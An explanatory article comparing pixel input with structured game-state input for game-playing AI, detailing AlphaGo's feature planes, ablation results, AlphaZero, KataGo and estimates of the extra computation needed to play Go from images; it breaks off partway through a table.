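# Learning to play games from pixels or from game state, and why AlphaGo was given the board

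## What is the difference between learning from pixels and learning from game state?

A program learning to play a game can receive the current situation as pixels or as game state. Pixel input is the picture on the screen, given as numbers for the colour of each dot. Game state is the game's own complete record of the situation, such as which stone is on which point of a board and whose turn it is. In 2013, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a neural network to play Atari video games from pixels. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, received the board position directly.

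In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it. Connected stones share their liberties, and a group with none left comes off the board.

### How an agent learns a game

Both programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Before that, AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of strong human players, as *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes. The learning program is called the agent, and the game is its environment. The agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and the next observation. It then adjusts itself to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In an Atari game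 the reward is the change in score. In Go it is zero until the game ends and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the learning method has to spread the credit for one result over about 150 moves.

A game's state is everything that bears on what can happen next, and the observation is what the agent receives. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the observation as a function of the state, o = O(s). O may return the state unchanged or draw it as a screen image, which may lose information. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), many places in a maze have a door, so seeing a door does not tell the agent where it is, and the right action may differ from place to place. This is called perceptual aliasing.

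A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. A policy network is a neural network that does this job: it takes the input and returns a probability for each move. A value network returns one number, an estimate of how well things will go from here, which in Go means who will win. Reward and value are different quantities. In the definitions of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reward measures immediate performance, while the value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. In symbols, value is the expected size of the return

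G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the coming rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the later ones count for less.

One classic way to learn values, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate a little towards the estimate that follows it. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, gives the rule as

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state, R the reward on the way there and α the step size. Suppose a program rates its position at 0.5, makes a move, and rates the next position at 0.8, with no reward in between. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first rating rises to 0.53. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used another method for AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned without human games. They took positions from games that the program had played against itself, and trained the network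 to predict the final winner and the moves that the program's own look-ahead had preferred.

Very small games need no network, because a table can hold one value for each state. Plaat gives the number of states as the reason for using networks. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10¹⁷² arrangements, so an agent has to generalise from the few it meets to the rest. The number of possible pictures is even larger. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the software that most Atari research uses. It gives the Atari 2600 screen as 160 × 210 dots in 128 colours, which allows about 10⁷⁰⁸⁰⁰ different pictures. The console's working memory has 1,024 bits and can hold only about 10³⁰⁸ different contents, so nearly all of those pictures will never appear in any game.

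For both boards and screens, researchers mostly build the network from convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window, often 3 × 3, over a grid and applies the same weights everywhere, so a pattern learned in one corner also counts in the others. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2017) uses a thought experiment to explain why this suits a board. If the squares were shuffled at random, in the same way every time, the learning task would be formally the same, but people could no longer play, because the patterns they rely on consist of neighbouring pieces. Convolution builds the information about which squares are neighbours into the network.

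If the input is a grid with one cell per point on the board, a 3 × 3 window covers a stone and everything next to it, but if the input is an image with 8 × 8 pixels per point, the same window covers only part of a stone. A network that learns from images therefore needs an encoder, a set of first layers that turn the image into a shorter list of numbers for the rest of the network.

Board-game programs usually add tree search. The program tries a sequence of moves from the current position, uses the rules to compute the position they lead to, evaluates that position, and carries the result back to the moves that led there. After many such trials, it favours the move it explored most. The positions in the tree are hypothetical, so no screen has shown them.

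### A scale of inputs

Pixels and game state are two ends of a scale, and real systems fall at various points along it. The closer an agent's input is to game state, the more of the situation someone has interpreted for the agent before it starts.

An agent that learns through a camera has the most to work out for itself. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pushes a real Atari joystick while a camera films a small display. Software shrinks each photo to 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. To help the agent, the builders put machine-readable tags on the display, four at the corners to locate the game within the photo and more at the side to signal the reward. The game keeps running while the robot responds, and about 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the display and the movement of the joystick, not counting the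 time the network takes to choose an action. Agents could learn on this equipment, but small differences between the conditions in training and in use lowered their scores significantly.

A rendered screen avoids the variation that a camera's lens, lighting and angle add to an image. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) took their frames from an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so every pixel had exactly the colour the game gave it. They converted the frames to greyscale, shrank and cropped them to 84 × 84 pixels, and gave the network the last four together, a total of 28,224 numbers.

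A learning program can be given a list of the objects on the screen instead of the pixels. Bellemare and colleagues tested a method called DISCO that detects the objects on an Atari screen, sorts them into classes and passes on their positions and velocities. This input is structured because each number stands for something in the game. But software had to find the objects first, and DISCO performed poorly compared with the other methods, especially on games for which the researchers had not tuned it.

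A network that is given the state of a board game does not have to find the pieces in an image. For Othello, which is played on an 8 × 8 board, Liskowski and colleagues gave their network two grids of 64 numbers. The first has a 1 wherever the player has a piece, and the second has a 1 wherever the opponent has one. Each grid is a feature plane, which has one number per point for one property. Together, the 128 numbers are a raw board input, which contains only the pieces, their recent history where the program needs it, and the status of any special rules. They are not affected by sensor noise, lighting or perspective.

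The first AlphaGo received the board and engineered features, quantities that its programmers computed from the state, such as the number of liberties of each group.

Game state can still be hard to learn from if it comes in an inconvenient form. Bellemare and colleagues also gave an agent the 1,024 bits of the console's memory, which is close to the full state of the game, and to their surprise it did not outperform the screen-based agents overall. In Boxing it scored 44 against 16 for the best screen-based method, but in H.E.R.O. it scored 3,281 against 6,459. The agent had no information about what each bit meant, whereas things that are close together in the game are also close together on the screen. It used a simple linear learner on single bits and pairs of bits, and a deep network might have learned more from the memory.

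### One Go position in three encodings

Take a game that is three moves old. Black played at column 4, row 4, White played right beside that stone at column 5, row 4, and Black then played far away at column 16, row 16. It is White's turn.

AlphaGo Zero's input for this position is a stack of 17 feature planes containing 6,137 bits, six of which are ones and the rest zeros. One plane marks the stones of the player to move, here White, and has one 1. Another marks the opponent's stones and has two. Similar pairs of planes cover the seven previous positions, and boards from before the start of the game count as empty. The seventeenth plane gives the colour to move, and is all zeros because it is White's turn.

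The first AlphaGo's policy network took 48 planes, or board-sized grids of numbers, as input. Three of them record whether a point holds the player's own stone, an opposing stone or nothing, and most of the others hold computed quantities, such as how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group has. If a lone white stone has a black stone on one of its four neighbouring points and the other three are empty, the input has a 1 at the white stone's point in the plane for groups with exactly three liberties. AlphaGo Zero had to learn to derive such facts from the stones.

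No version of AlphaGo took pixels as input, but the board could be drawn with 8 × 8 pixels per point, each pixel with a red, green and blue value. White's stone would then be a patch of 64 pixels, or 192 numbers.

| Encoding | Shape | Numbers | What one number stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 19 × 19 × 17 | 6,137 | a stone of one side on one point at one moment, or the colour to move |
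| First AlphaGo, policy network | 19 × 19 × 48 | 17,328 | a stone, or a computed fact about one point |
| Drawing of the board | 152 × 152 × 3 | 69,312 | the amount of one colour in one dot |

The drawing is the largest of the three but contains the least information, because it shows only the current stones. AlphaGo Zero encodes those stones in two planes, which take 722 bits. The drawing uses 96 times as many numbers, and the usual image format stores each number in eight bits instead of one.

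### Two meanings of "raw"

People often disagree about whether AlphaGo learned from raw data, largely because researchers use "raw" in two senses. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe the network's input as the "raw board representation" of the position and its history, meaning that nobody added engineered features to the stones. In the Atari paper, Mnih and colleagues describe theirs as "raw pixels", meaning that the input is the screen, although they turned the frames grey and shrank them first. AlphaGo Zero learned from raw data only in the first sense.

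Other wording in the Go papers makes the mistake easier to make. Silver and colleagues introduced the first AlphaGo by listing what convolutional networks had done for image classification, face recognition and Atari games, and then wrote that they "pass in the board position as a 19 × 19 image". An image here is any grid of numbers with the shape that convolutional layers expect. This one has one cell per point on the board and no colours. The AlphaGo Zero paper also uses the term "raw neural network" for the program playing without tree search, so "raw" does not describe the input.

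### What one picture leaves out

The seventeen planes of AlphaGo Zero contain several things that a drawing of the current board does not, including earlier positions. Go forbids repeating a position. When Black captures a single stone, White can sometimes capture straight back and restore the previous board, and without the rule this could go on forever. Two boards that look identical can therefore differ in whether a certain capture is legal, depending on the earlier positions. Silver and colleagues give this as the reason for the history planes.

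The drawing also does not show whose turn it is. Counting stones is not a reliable way to work it out, because captures remove stones and a player may pass.

White receives extra points for moving second, known as komi, which came to 7.5 in AlphaGo's official games. The stones on the board don't show komi. AlphaGo Zero's planes distinguish the player's own stones from the opponent's, so without the seventeenth plane the network would receive the same input for a nearly level position as White, which wins on komi, and for the same position with the colours swapped, which loses. None of the planes gives the size of the komi. The network learns it from the results of its training games, and for the same reason the first AlphaGo's value network was good only for a komi of 7.5.

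In video games, motion is the information most often missing from a single frame. A frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. Mnih and colleagues note that many different emulator states produce the same screen, so they gave their agent four frames at once, a technique now known as frame stacking. Echchahed and Castro mention another solution, the recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

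Two planes showing only the current stones would have the same gaps. A picture can be completed as the planes were, by supplying several in a row and drawing a marker for the side to move, so completeness does not distinguish pixel input from structured input. An agent could in principle work out the state from the complete picture, and the picture contains nothing that the state lacks, because a program drew it from the state. The remaining question is what an agent gains or loses by being given the picture instead of the state.

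## What did AlphaGo and its successors receive as input?

The versions of AlphaGo differed in how many engineered features, computed from the stones beforehand, they received. The version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 received 48 planes for each position, most of them engineered features. AlphaGo Zero, two years later, received 17 planes, none of them engineered features. KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2019, receives 18 planes, half of them engineered features.

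### The 48 planes of the first AlphaGo

A plane holds only zeros and ones, so a count needs several planes. Eight planes encode the number of liberties. The first marks groups with exactly one liberty, the second marks groups with two, and so on up to the eighth, which marks groups with eight or more. This one-hot encoding lets the network learn a separate weight for each count, which suits Go because losing the second-to-last liberty matters far more than losing the eighth.

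The features that Silver and colleagues chose involve a few Go terms. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. A self-atari is a move that leaves the player's own stones in atari. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent cannot capture a group with two separate eyes, so players almost never fill their own. In a ladder, the attacker puts a group in atari, the defender adds a stone to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes that liberty away. The sequence repeats diagonally across the board. The defender's stones are captured if they reach the edge, but they usually escape if they meet a friendly stone on the way.

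| Feature | Planes | What the planes record at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Stone colour | 3 | own stone, opposing stone or empty |
| Ones | 1 | 1 everywhere |
| Turns since | 8 | age of the stone, in turns |
| Liberties | 8 | liberties of the group there |
| Capture size | 8 | how many opposing stones a move there would capture |
| Self-atari size | 8 | how many of the player's own stones a move there would expose to capture |
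| Liberties after move | 8 | liberties that the new stone's group would have |
| Ladder capture | 1 | whether a move there wins a ladder |
| Ladder escape | 1 | whether a move there escapes from a ladder |
| Sensibleness | 1 | whether a move there is legal and leaves the player's own eyes open |
| Zeros | 1 | 0 everywhere |

In the earlier example game, Black played at column 4, row 4, White right beside that stone at column 5, row 4, and Black at column 16, row 16. The stones were played on different turns, so each has its 1 in a different "turns since" plane. If White now plays at column 6, row 4, the new stone joins the first white stone, and the pair has five liberties. The plane for five liberties after the move therefore has a 1 at column 6, row 4, although no stone stands there. The program gets that number by playing the move on its own copy of the board and counting the liberties.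 The whole stack is a table with 48 entries for each of the 361 points.

The plane of ones probably marks the edge of the board. The first layer's window reaches past the edge, so the program surrounds the board with a border of zeros. In the plane of ones, that border differs from every real point. The plane of zeros carries no information.

AlphaGo's value network received the same 48 planes, plus one for the colour to move. During the search, AlphaGo also finished many games at high speed to see who would win, choosing the moves with a much simpler program, the rollout policy. This program used the colour and liberty count of each point in two small areas, the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a possible move and a diamond of 12 points around the previous move. It also used a few handcrafted features for what Silver and colleagues call common-sense Go rules. The rollout policy chose the same move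 as a human expert 24.2% of the time, less than half as often as the policy network.

### What the engineered features added

Silver and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure how much performance drops. They trained versions of the policy network on human games from the KGS Go server, using the first 4, 12 or 20 planes of the list or all 48. Each version had 192 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer. They measured how often each version's top choice matched the human's move. Then each version played against the network that AlphaGo used in its match, both by choosing moves directly and as part of AlphaGo's full search.

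| Planes | What this step adds | Accuracy at predicting expert moves | Wins without search | Wins inside the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | stones and the plane of ones | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 | age of each stone | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 | everything else | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the match network playing itself, hence the 50%.

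Move history accounts for 7.1 of the 7.8 points of accuracy between the smallest input and the largest, and the other 36 planes, which hold engineered features, account for 0.7. The engineered features account for a much larger share of the gain in win rate. Without search, history raised the win rate from 25% to 30%, and the engineered features raised it from 30% to 50%. Inside the search, history added 19 percentage points and the engineered features added 16. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the usual formula puts the gains inside the search at about 185 points for history and 115 for the engineered features.

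Accuracy is a poor guide to playing strength because it measures how well a network imitates people. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, deliberately left move history out of their network's input. They feared that a network given the last few moves would learn to play near them, which predicts experts well without any judgement of the position. In principle, the best move does not depend on how the position arose, apart from the rule against repetition. Clark and Storkey cited earlier work by Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair, whose network's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, found that several of their networks had nearly the same accuracy but very different win rates. They wrote that a network may predict most ordinary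 moves correctly and still lose because it misses the one or two critical ones. Liberty counts and ladder results are most useful in the positions where those critical moves arise.

The main text of the AlphaGo paper gives a different comparison, which overstates how much the features improved accuracy. It reports 57.0% with all features and 55.7% "using only raw board position and move history", but according to the full results, the first network had 256 filters per layer and the second had 192. Both figures come from averaging the network's predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. With 192 filters in both networks and a single orientation, the gap shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.7. Going from 192 to 256 filters, with all 48 planes, adds another 0.5 points.

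### Earlier networks and the effect of depth

Clark and Storkey's network received seven planes of game information. Three marked the player's stones with one, two, or three or more liberties, three did the same for the opponent's stones, and one marked any point where the repetition rule barred the player from moving. An extra plane distinguished points beyond the edge of the board from empty ones. In a five-layer test network, replacing the liberty planes with planes showing only the stones lowered accuracy from 36.77% to 35.65%. In the ablation of AlphaGo's 13-layer network, adding liberties to stones and history did not change accuracy. A deeper network can compute more from the stones alone, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

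The number of layers also limits how far a stone can be from a move and still affect the network's rating of it. Each layer with 3 × 3 windows extends the reach by one point. AlphaGo's policy network had one layer with 5 × 5 windows and eleven with 3 × 3 windows, so its rating of a move could depend on stones up to 13 rows or columns away. A ladder can run across 18 rows or columns. If it starts near one corner, the stone that decides its outcome may be out of reach, and the network could then get the outcome only from the ladder planes.

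*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes the direct predecessor of AlphaGo's policy network, and all four authors later worked on AlphaGo. The network's input had 36 planes. Most of the features reappear in AlphaGo's input with more levels, such as liberties, which went from four planes to eight. The researchers reported that the ladder plane brought only a small benefit. Nine planes, which have no counterpart among AlphaGo's 48, gave the rank of the human player whose move the network was learning to predict. This allowed the researchers to train on games by weaker players and then have the network imitate a strong one. The network won 49% of its games against a fixed opponent when set to the lowest rank and 68% when set to the highest.

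Tian and Zhu at Facebook used 25 input planes for their program darkforest and avoided every feature that requires playing a move ahead, such as liberties after the move. Four of the 25 were optional and encoded the border, the distance from the centre, and a rough guess at each side's territory based on whose stones were closer. These made little difference to accuracy or win rates.

### AlphaGo Zero's 17 planes

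AlphaGo Zero's input planes hold the stones of the last eight positions and the colour to move. A forbidden repetition can span more than eight positions, but the network does not have to detect it, because a separate program that contains the rules supplies the list of legal moves.

That program comes first in Silver and colleagues' list of all the domain knowledge AlphaGo Zero uses. They define domain knowledge as whatever someone would have to replace before the same method could learn a different game of this type. The search uses the rules to compute the positions it reaches and to score finished games. The second item is the scoring method used in training, the Tromp-Taylor rules. These are a formal version of Go scoring that gives a result even when a game stops before the borders between territories are settled.

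The third item is that the input planes have the shape of the board, so "the neural network architecture is matched to the grid-structure of the board". The last item is symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so the program trained on all eight versions of each position. Go also treats the two colours alike, apart from komi, so the planes separate the stones of the player to move from the opponent's instead of Black's from White's.

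The program had no ladder planes, no rollout policy, and no rule of thumb against filling its own eyes. All earlier programs had used that rule, and the first AlphaGo received it as its sensibleness plane.

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The two programs differed in much more than their input, so the result does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that engineered features hold a program back. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, searched without rollouts, and used one network for both policy and value. That network consisted of residual blocks, which add their input to their output and so make very deep networks easier to train. Silver and colleagues measured the effects of two of these changes separately, but not the effect of the change in input. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value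 networks added about 600 more.

A match against AlphaGo Master came closer to a fair test, because Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. But Master had started from human games and used both rollouts and engineered features, so the score reflects all three differences. The two matches show that a program can reach superhuman strength without engineered features, but not whether those features would have helped AlphaGo Zero.

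Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about the input. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero's network to predict human moves, as they had trained the first AlphaGo's. It predicted 60.4% of the moves in the KGS test set correctly, compared with 55.9% for a 12-layer network of the older type that used all 48 input planes. The larger network was therefore 4.5 percentage points more accurate without engineered features, which had added 0.7 points to the older network's accuracy. Even the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero's network has 39 convolutional layers in its main part, enough for information to cross the whole board.

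### AlphaZero's planes for chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. Its program, AlphaZero, kept the 17 planes for Go. Chess needs more because it has six types of piece and several rules that depend on earlier moves. Each of the last eight positions takes 14 planes: six for the player's pieces, six for the opponent's and two that count repetitions. Seven more planes give the player's colour, the move number, both sides' castling rights and the number of moves without progress, since 50 such moves make a draw, bringing the total to 119. Shogi takes 362 planes, partly because captured pieces can return to the board on the other side, so the input has to include the pieces each player has captured.

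None of these planes records which pieces are under attack or how safe a king is. Earlier chess networks often received such information; NeuroChess, for example, used 175 handcrafted features. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time. Silver and colleagues add that training worked well with many reasonable encodings.

### KataGo and the return of engineered features

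An ablation on KataGo comes closest to the test missing from the AlphaGo matches. Wu built KataGo to find out how much computation self-play learning needs (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random moves and learns only from its own games.

Nine of KataGo's 18 planes hold the basic situation: which points are on the board, where the stones are, the last five moves and any point that the repetition rule forbids. The other nine hold engineered features. Three mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and four deal with ladders. The last two mark areas that an algorithm can prove are "pass-alive", meaning they stay safe even if their owner passes every turn.

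KataGo also receives ten numbers that describe the game as a whole, including the komi and the version of the rules. Because the komi is an input, KataGo can play with different komi values, unlike AlphaGo.

Wu then trained a version without the engineered features and without two small optimisations that shorten the end of the game. After about two days of training it reached 1,168 Elo, while the full program reached 1,329 with the same amount of computation. The 161-point gap means the full program would win about 72% of games between the two. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much computation as the full program to reach 1,168 Elo. Wu describes these factors as approximate and expects them to differ in a longer run. The experiment does not separate the effect of the features from that of the two optimisations.

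Go-specific features therefore still save computation, and Wu concludes that AlphaZero "does not yet obsolete even simple additional tuning". But the features explain only a small part of KataGo's efficiency. KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. Removing a change to the training targets slowed training by a factor of 1.65, slightly more than removing the features did. That change trains KataGo to predict the final score and the owner of each point as well as the winner, so it can also learn from a lost game where on the board it went wrong.

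### What the strongest programs receive today

KataGo's developers still train it with volunteers' help. The project's 2023 description, reproduced in Le Bottin Linux's *KataGo 15994*, still lists game-specific features among the sources of its speed. In September 2026, KataGo's training site reported good progress with transformers, networks in which each point on the board can exchange information directly with every other point. The input is still a board position. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a network that takes a position and returns likely moves and each player's chance of winning.

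Sagri, Cazenave and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers for Computer Go*, adapted an image transformer to Go. Such models usually shrink the image early on to reduce computation, but the researchers removed this step because each of the 361 points on the board can matter. Their input had 31 planes, including the stones of the current and two previous positions, the colour to move and ladders.

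Chess engines have moved towards more engineered input. The 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18 describe a new network whose input layer also receives "Threat Inputs", features that record which pieces are under threat. AlphaZero's network had to work this out from the pieces. Precomputed threats are more useful to Stockfish because it can search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, which leaves very little time to evaluate each one.

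### Does structured input smuggle in human knowledge?

AlphaGo's input contains the rules of the game, the grid of the board and, in some versions, strategic concepts. Some people object that its success owed much to human knowledge of Go hidden in that input. Whether they are right depends on which of these count as knowledge.

Human players also learn the rules before their first game, and a program that searches ahead needs them whatever its network receives. Of the first AlphaGo's 48 planes, 45 hold stones, their ages, constants, or quantities that follow from applying the rules at most one move ahead. Liberties are part of the rules, since a group without liberties leaves the board. Still, somebody who knew Go decided that liberties were worth computing and that, say, the number of stones in each row was not. The ablations give a rough estimate of how much that kind of selection helped.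 Without the selected features, AlphaGo with search was about 115 Elo points weaker and KataGo needed 1.55 times the computation, though both figures include the effect of a few strategic features.

Matching the network to the grid builds in which points are neighbours, but convolution would do the same for a picture of the board. The board's symmetries are more specific knowledge, and AlphaZero did not use them even in Go, where they hold. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

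The objection is mainly about strategic concepts, and the first AlphaGo did receive some. The two ladder planes and the sensibleness plane reflect what players have learned about good moves, and the rollout policy used handcrafted features. Much more of this knowledge came from the training data, 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. AlphaGo Zero received neither the concepts nor the games. After three hours of training it chased captures greedily, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it played with a grasp of territory and of which groups could survive. It found several corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred previously unknown variations. It understood ladders only late in training.

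It is hard to say whether KataGo's input contains human knowledge. Wu writes that KataGo "makes no use of outside strategic knowledge", but its input includes information about ladders. Although the rules alone determine whether a ladder works, human players discovered that this was worth checking. If choosing to include ladders counts as using human knowledge, then KataGo uses some, even though it did not learn from human games.

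Pixel input would have left the rules and the grid in place and added the task of finding the stones in a picture, which tests a program's vision rather than its understanding of Go. Part of the objection does apply to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, because people had to write a new encoding for each game, with castling rights for chess and prisoners for shogi. They could do so because the rules of these games define exactly what a position consists of.

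## How much computation would it cost to play Go from pictures?

A program that applies the rules of Go already holds the position in memory as a list of stones. If its network received a drawing of the board instead, the first layers would have to find those stones again, which would bring the program no closer to a good move. People often give this as the reason AlphaGo received the board directly. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much computation would be wasted. The AlphaGo papers report no version that played from pictures, so the extra computation has to be calculated. It can stay below 2% for a clean drawing that lines up with the network's windows, but a careless design can make the network use 64 times as much computation.

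### Counting the multiplications

Nearly all the work in a convolutional network consists of multiplying inputs by weights. At every cell of its output grid, a layer multiplies each number inside its window by a weight, and it does this once for every plane it produces. The number of multiplications is therefore

output height × output width × window area × input planes × output planes

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network in enough detail to apply this formula. The first layer reads the 17 input planes through 3 × 3 windows and produces 256 planes, which takes 19 × 19 × 9 × 17 × 256, or about 14 million, multiplications. The next 38 layers, grouped into 19 residual blocks of two, each read 256 planes and produce 256, so each layer takes 19 × 19 × 9 × 256 × 256, or about 213 million, multiplications. The last few layers, which compute move probabilities and a value,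 add less than a million. Evaluating one position therefore takes about 8.1 billion multiplications.

If each drawing of the board has 8 × 8 pixels per point, it measures 152 × 152 pixels in three colours. The input must cover the last eight positions, so it consists of eight drawings, or 24 colour planes. A suitable first layer has an 8 × 8 window that moves eight pixels at a time (a "stride" of 8), so each window covers exactly one point. If the layer produces 256 planes, it takes 19 × 19 × 64 × 24 × 256 multiplications, or about 142 million. That is 1.75% of AlphaGo Zero's 8.1 billion. The new layer can also replace that network's first layer, so the net increase is 1.6%. One more plane for the colour to move would add 6 million multiplications.

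A single layer is enough because a clean drawing is easy to read. If black stones have brightness 0, white stones 1 and the empty board about 0.6, a filter that averages the brightness in its window and responds only above 0.8 finds the white stones, and one that responds only below 0.3 finds the black ones. Grid lines and the corners around a round stone shift these averages too little to confuse the three cases. Sixteen such filters, two for each drawing, would rebuild AlphaGo Zero's stone planes, apart from sorting the colours into the player's own and the opponent's. They would take about 9 million multiplications, or 0.1% of the total.

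Measurements of the first AlphaGo fit this estimate. Silver and colleagues timed its policy network with 4, 12, 20 and 48 input planes, and one evaluation took 4.8 milliseconds in all four cases. By the formula, going from 4 planes to 48 raises the work in the first layer from 7 million to 83 million multiplications, out of about 1.4 billion for the whole network.

### Designs that cost much more

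An 8 × 8 layer with one window per point works only if the designer knows where the grid is. In video games, objects can move by single pixels, so networks that play them usually shrink the image in several stages. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes such an encoder for MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned all these games with one algorithm. For Atari, the encoder halves the image's height and width four times, with several residual blocks between the steps. If the same encoder read the Go drawings and stopped at 19 × 19, it would take about 9.1 billion multiplications, more than AlphaGo Zero's entire network.

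The design that needs the most computation never shrinks the picture, so each layer works on 152 × 152 cells instead of 19 × 19, which is 64 times as many. This network would probably also be worse at Go. Each 3 × 3 layer lets a cell use information from one cell farther away, and in this design a cell is a single pixel. After 39 layers, a cell could reflect only stones within 39 pixels, or less than five points on the board. Only the fully connected layers at the end, which read the whole board at once, could combine information from farther apart.

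| How the network gets the position | Multiplications per position | Relative to AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Stone planes, no picture | 8.1 billion | 1 |
| 8 × 8 layer with 16 outputs, in front of the same network | 8.1 billion | 1.001 |
| 8 × 8 layer with 256 outputs, replacing the first layer | 8.2 billion | 1.016 |
| Gradual shrinking, as in MuZero's Atari encoder | 17.2 billion | 2.1 |
| Full picture resolution in every layer | 519 billion | 64 |

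These figures include only multiplications and are based on the assumption that computing time grows in proportion to them. They exclude the extra training a network may need before it can recognize the board position in the pictures.

Reading a picture takes up a larger share of the computation in a small network. The work of the 8 × 8 layer grows in proportion to the number of planes it produces, while the work in the rest of the network grows with the number of blocks and the square of the number of planes, which is also how Wu estimates a network's computation. KataGo's training began with 6 blocks of 96 planes, because small networks reduce the computation needed for the early games. Such a network takes about 375 million multiplications per position, and an 8 × 8 layer that produces 96 planes would add 53 million, or 14%.

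Photographs of a board are harder to read than drawings. If the camera is at an angle, the points no longer fall into regular windows, distant stones look smaller, and shadows change the brightness of the wood. The network then needs something like the 9.1-billion encoder, or other software has to find the board and straighten the image first. The corner tags on the Atari robot's display served this purpose.

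A camera can photograph the position on the table but not the positions that a search considers. The sensible way to play from photographs is to read the board once per move, turn it into a list of stones, and search from there. AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates up to 1,600 positions per move, using about 13 trillion multiplications. Running an image encoder that uses 9.1 billion multiplications once per move adds less than 0.1% to that. Pictures add much computation only if the network that evaluates positions during the search also has to read them.

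### Drawing positions that nobody has played

If the network reads pictures inside the search, the program has to draw every position it evaluates. The program gets each position by applying the rules to a list of stones, so it would draw the stones only for the network to work out from the picture where they are.

AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, which leaves 250 microseconds per position. An ordinary Go program that draws to a window on the screen would be far too slow, since at 60 pictures per second, 1,600 positions take 27 seconds. A purpose-built drawing routine would be much faster. Two successive positions differ by one new stone and any captured ones, so the routine can copy the previous picture, about 69 kilobytes, and repaint a few patches. That should take a modern processor roughly ten microseconds. The other seven pictures in the history already exist,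 because the program drew them for earlier positions. Drawing a Go board also takes far less computation than rendering a three-dimensional game such as Dota 2, where the computation needed for rendering was one reason to train the agent on game data.

Moving the pictures to the chip that runs the network is a bigger problem. AlphaGo Zero's input has 6,137 bits, or about 0.8 kilobytes. Eight colour pictures at one byte per value take up about 550 kilobytes, roughly 720 times as much. At 4,000 positions per second, the data flow rises from 3 megabytes to 2.2 gigabytes per second.

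The program sends positions to the chip in small groups because a search can't wait long for each answer. AlphaGo Zero evaluated eight at a time, and the first AlphaGo only one. The pictures for eight positions total 4.4 megabytes and take about 0.4 milliseconds to send over a connection that carries 10 gigabytes per second. If four chips share the work, as they did in AlphaGo Zero's matches, each has about 8 milliseconds per group. The transfer would take about 5% as long as the evaluation, so it would add more time than the extra layer does. Drawing the pictures on the chip, or transferring them while the chip works on the previous group, could avoid most of this delay.

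Training also needs the pictures. MuZero learns from recent experience held in memory, which for board games is the last million games. For Atari, it keeps only 125,000 sequences of 200 steps each, and Schrittwieser and colleagues mention that visual observations are larger. A Go program could save space by storing only the moves, but it would have to redraw the positions each time it learned from them.

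### What slower evaluation costs in playing strength

With a slower network, the search covers fewer positions in the same time. Silver and colleagues tested how much this can weaken play in an experiment on the first AlphaGo. Averaging the network's answers over several rotations and reflections of a position makes them slightly more accurate, but each additional orientation requires another evaluation. The researchers tested this averaging with a network of 256 filters per layer, which played against AlphaGo's match network, which had 192 filters per layer and used a single orientation.

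| Orientations | Accuracy at predicting expert moves | Time per evaluation | Wins without search | Wins inside the full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
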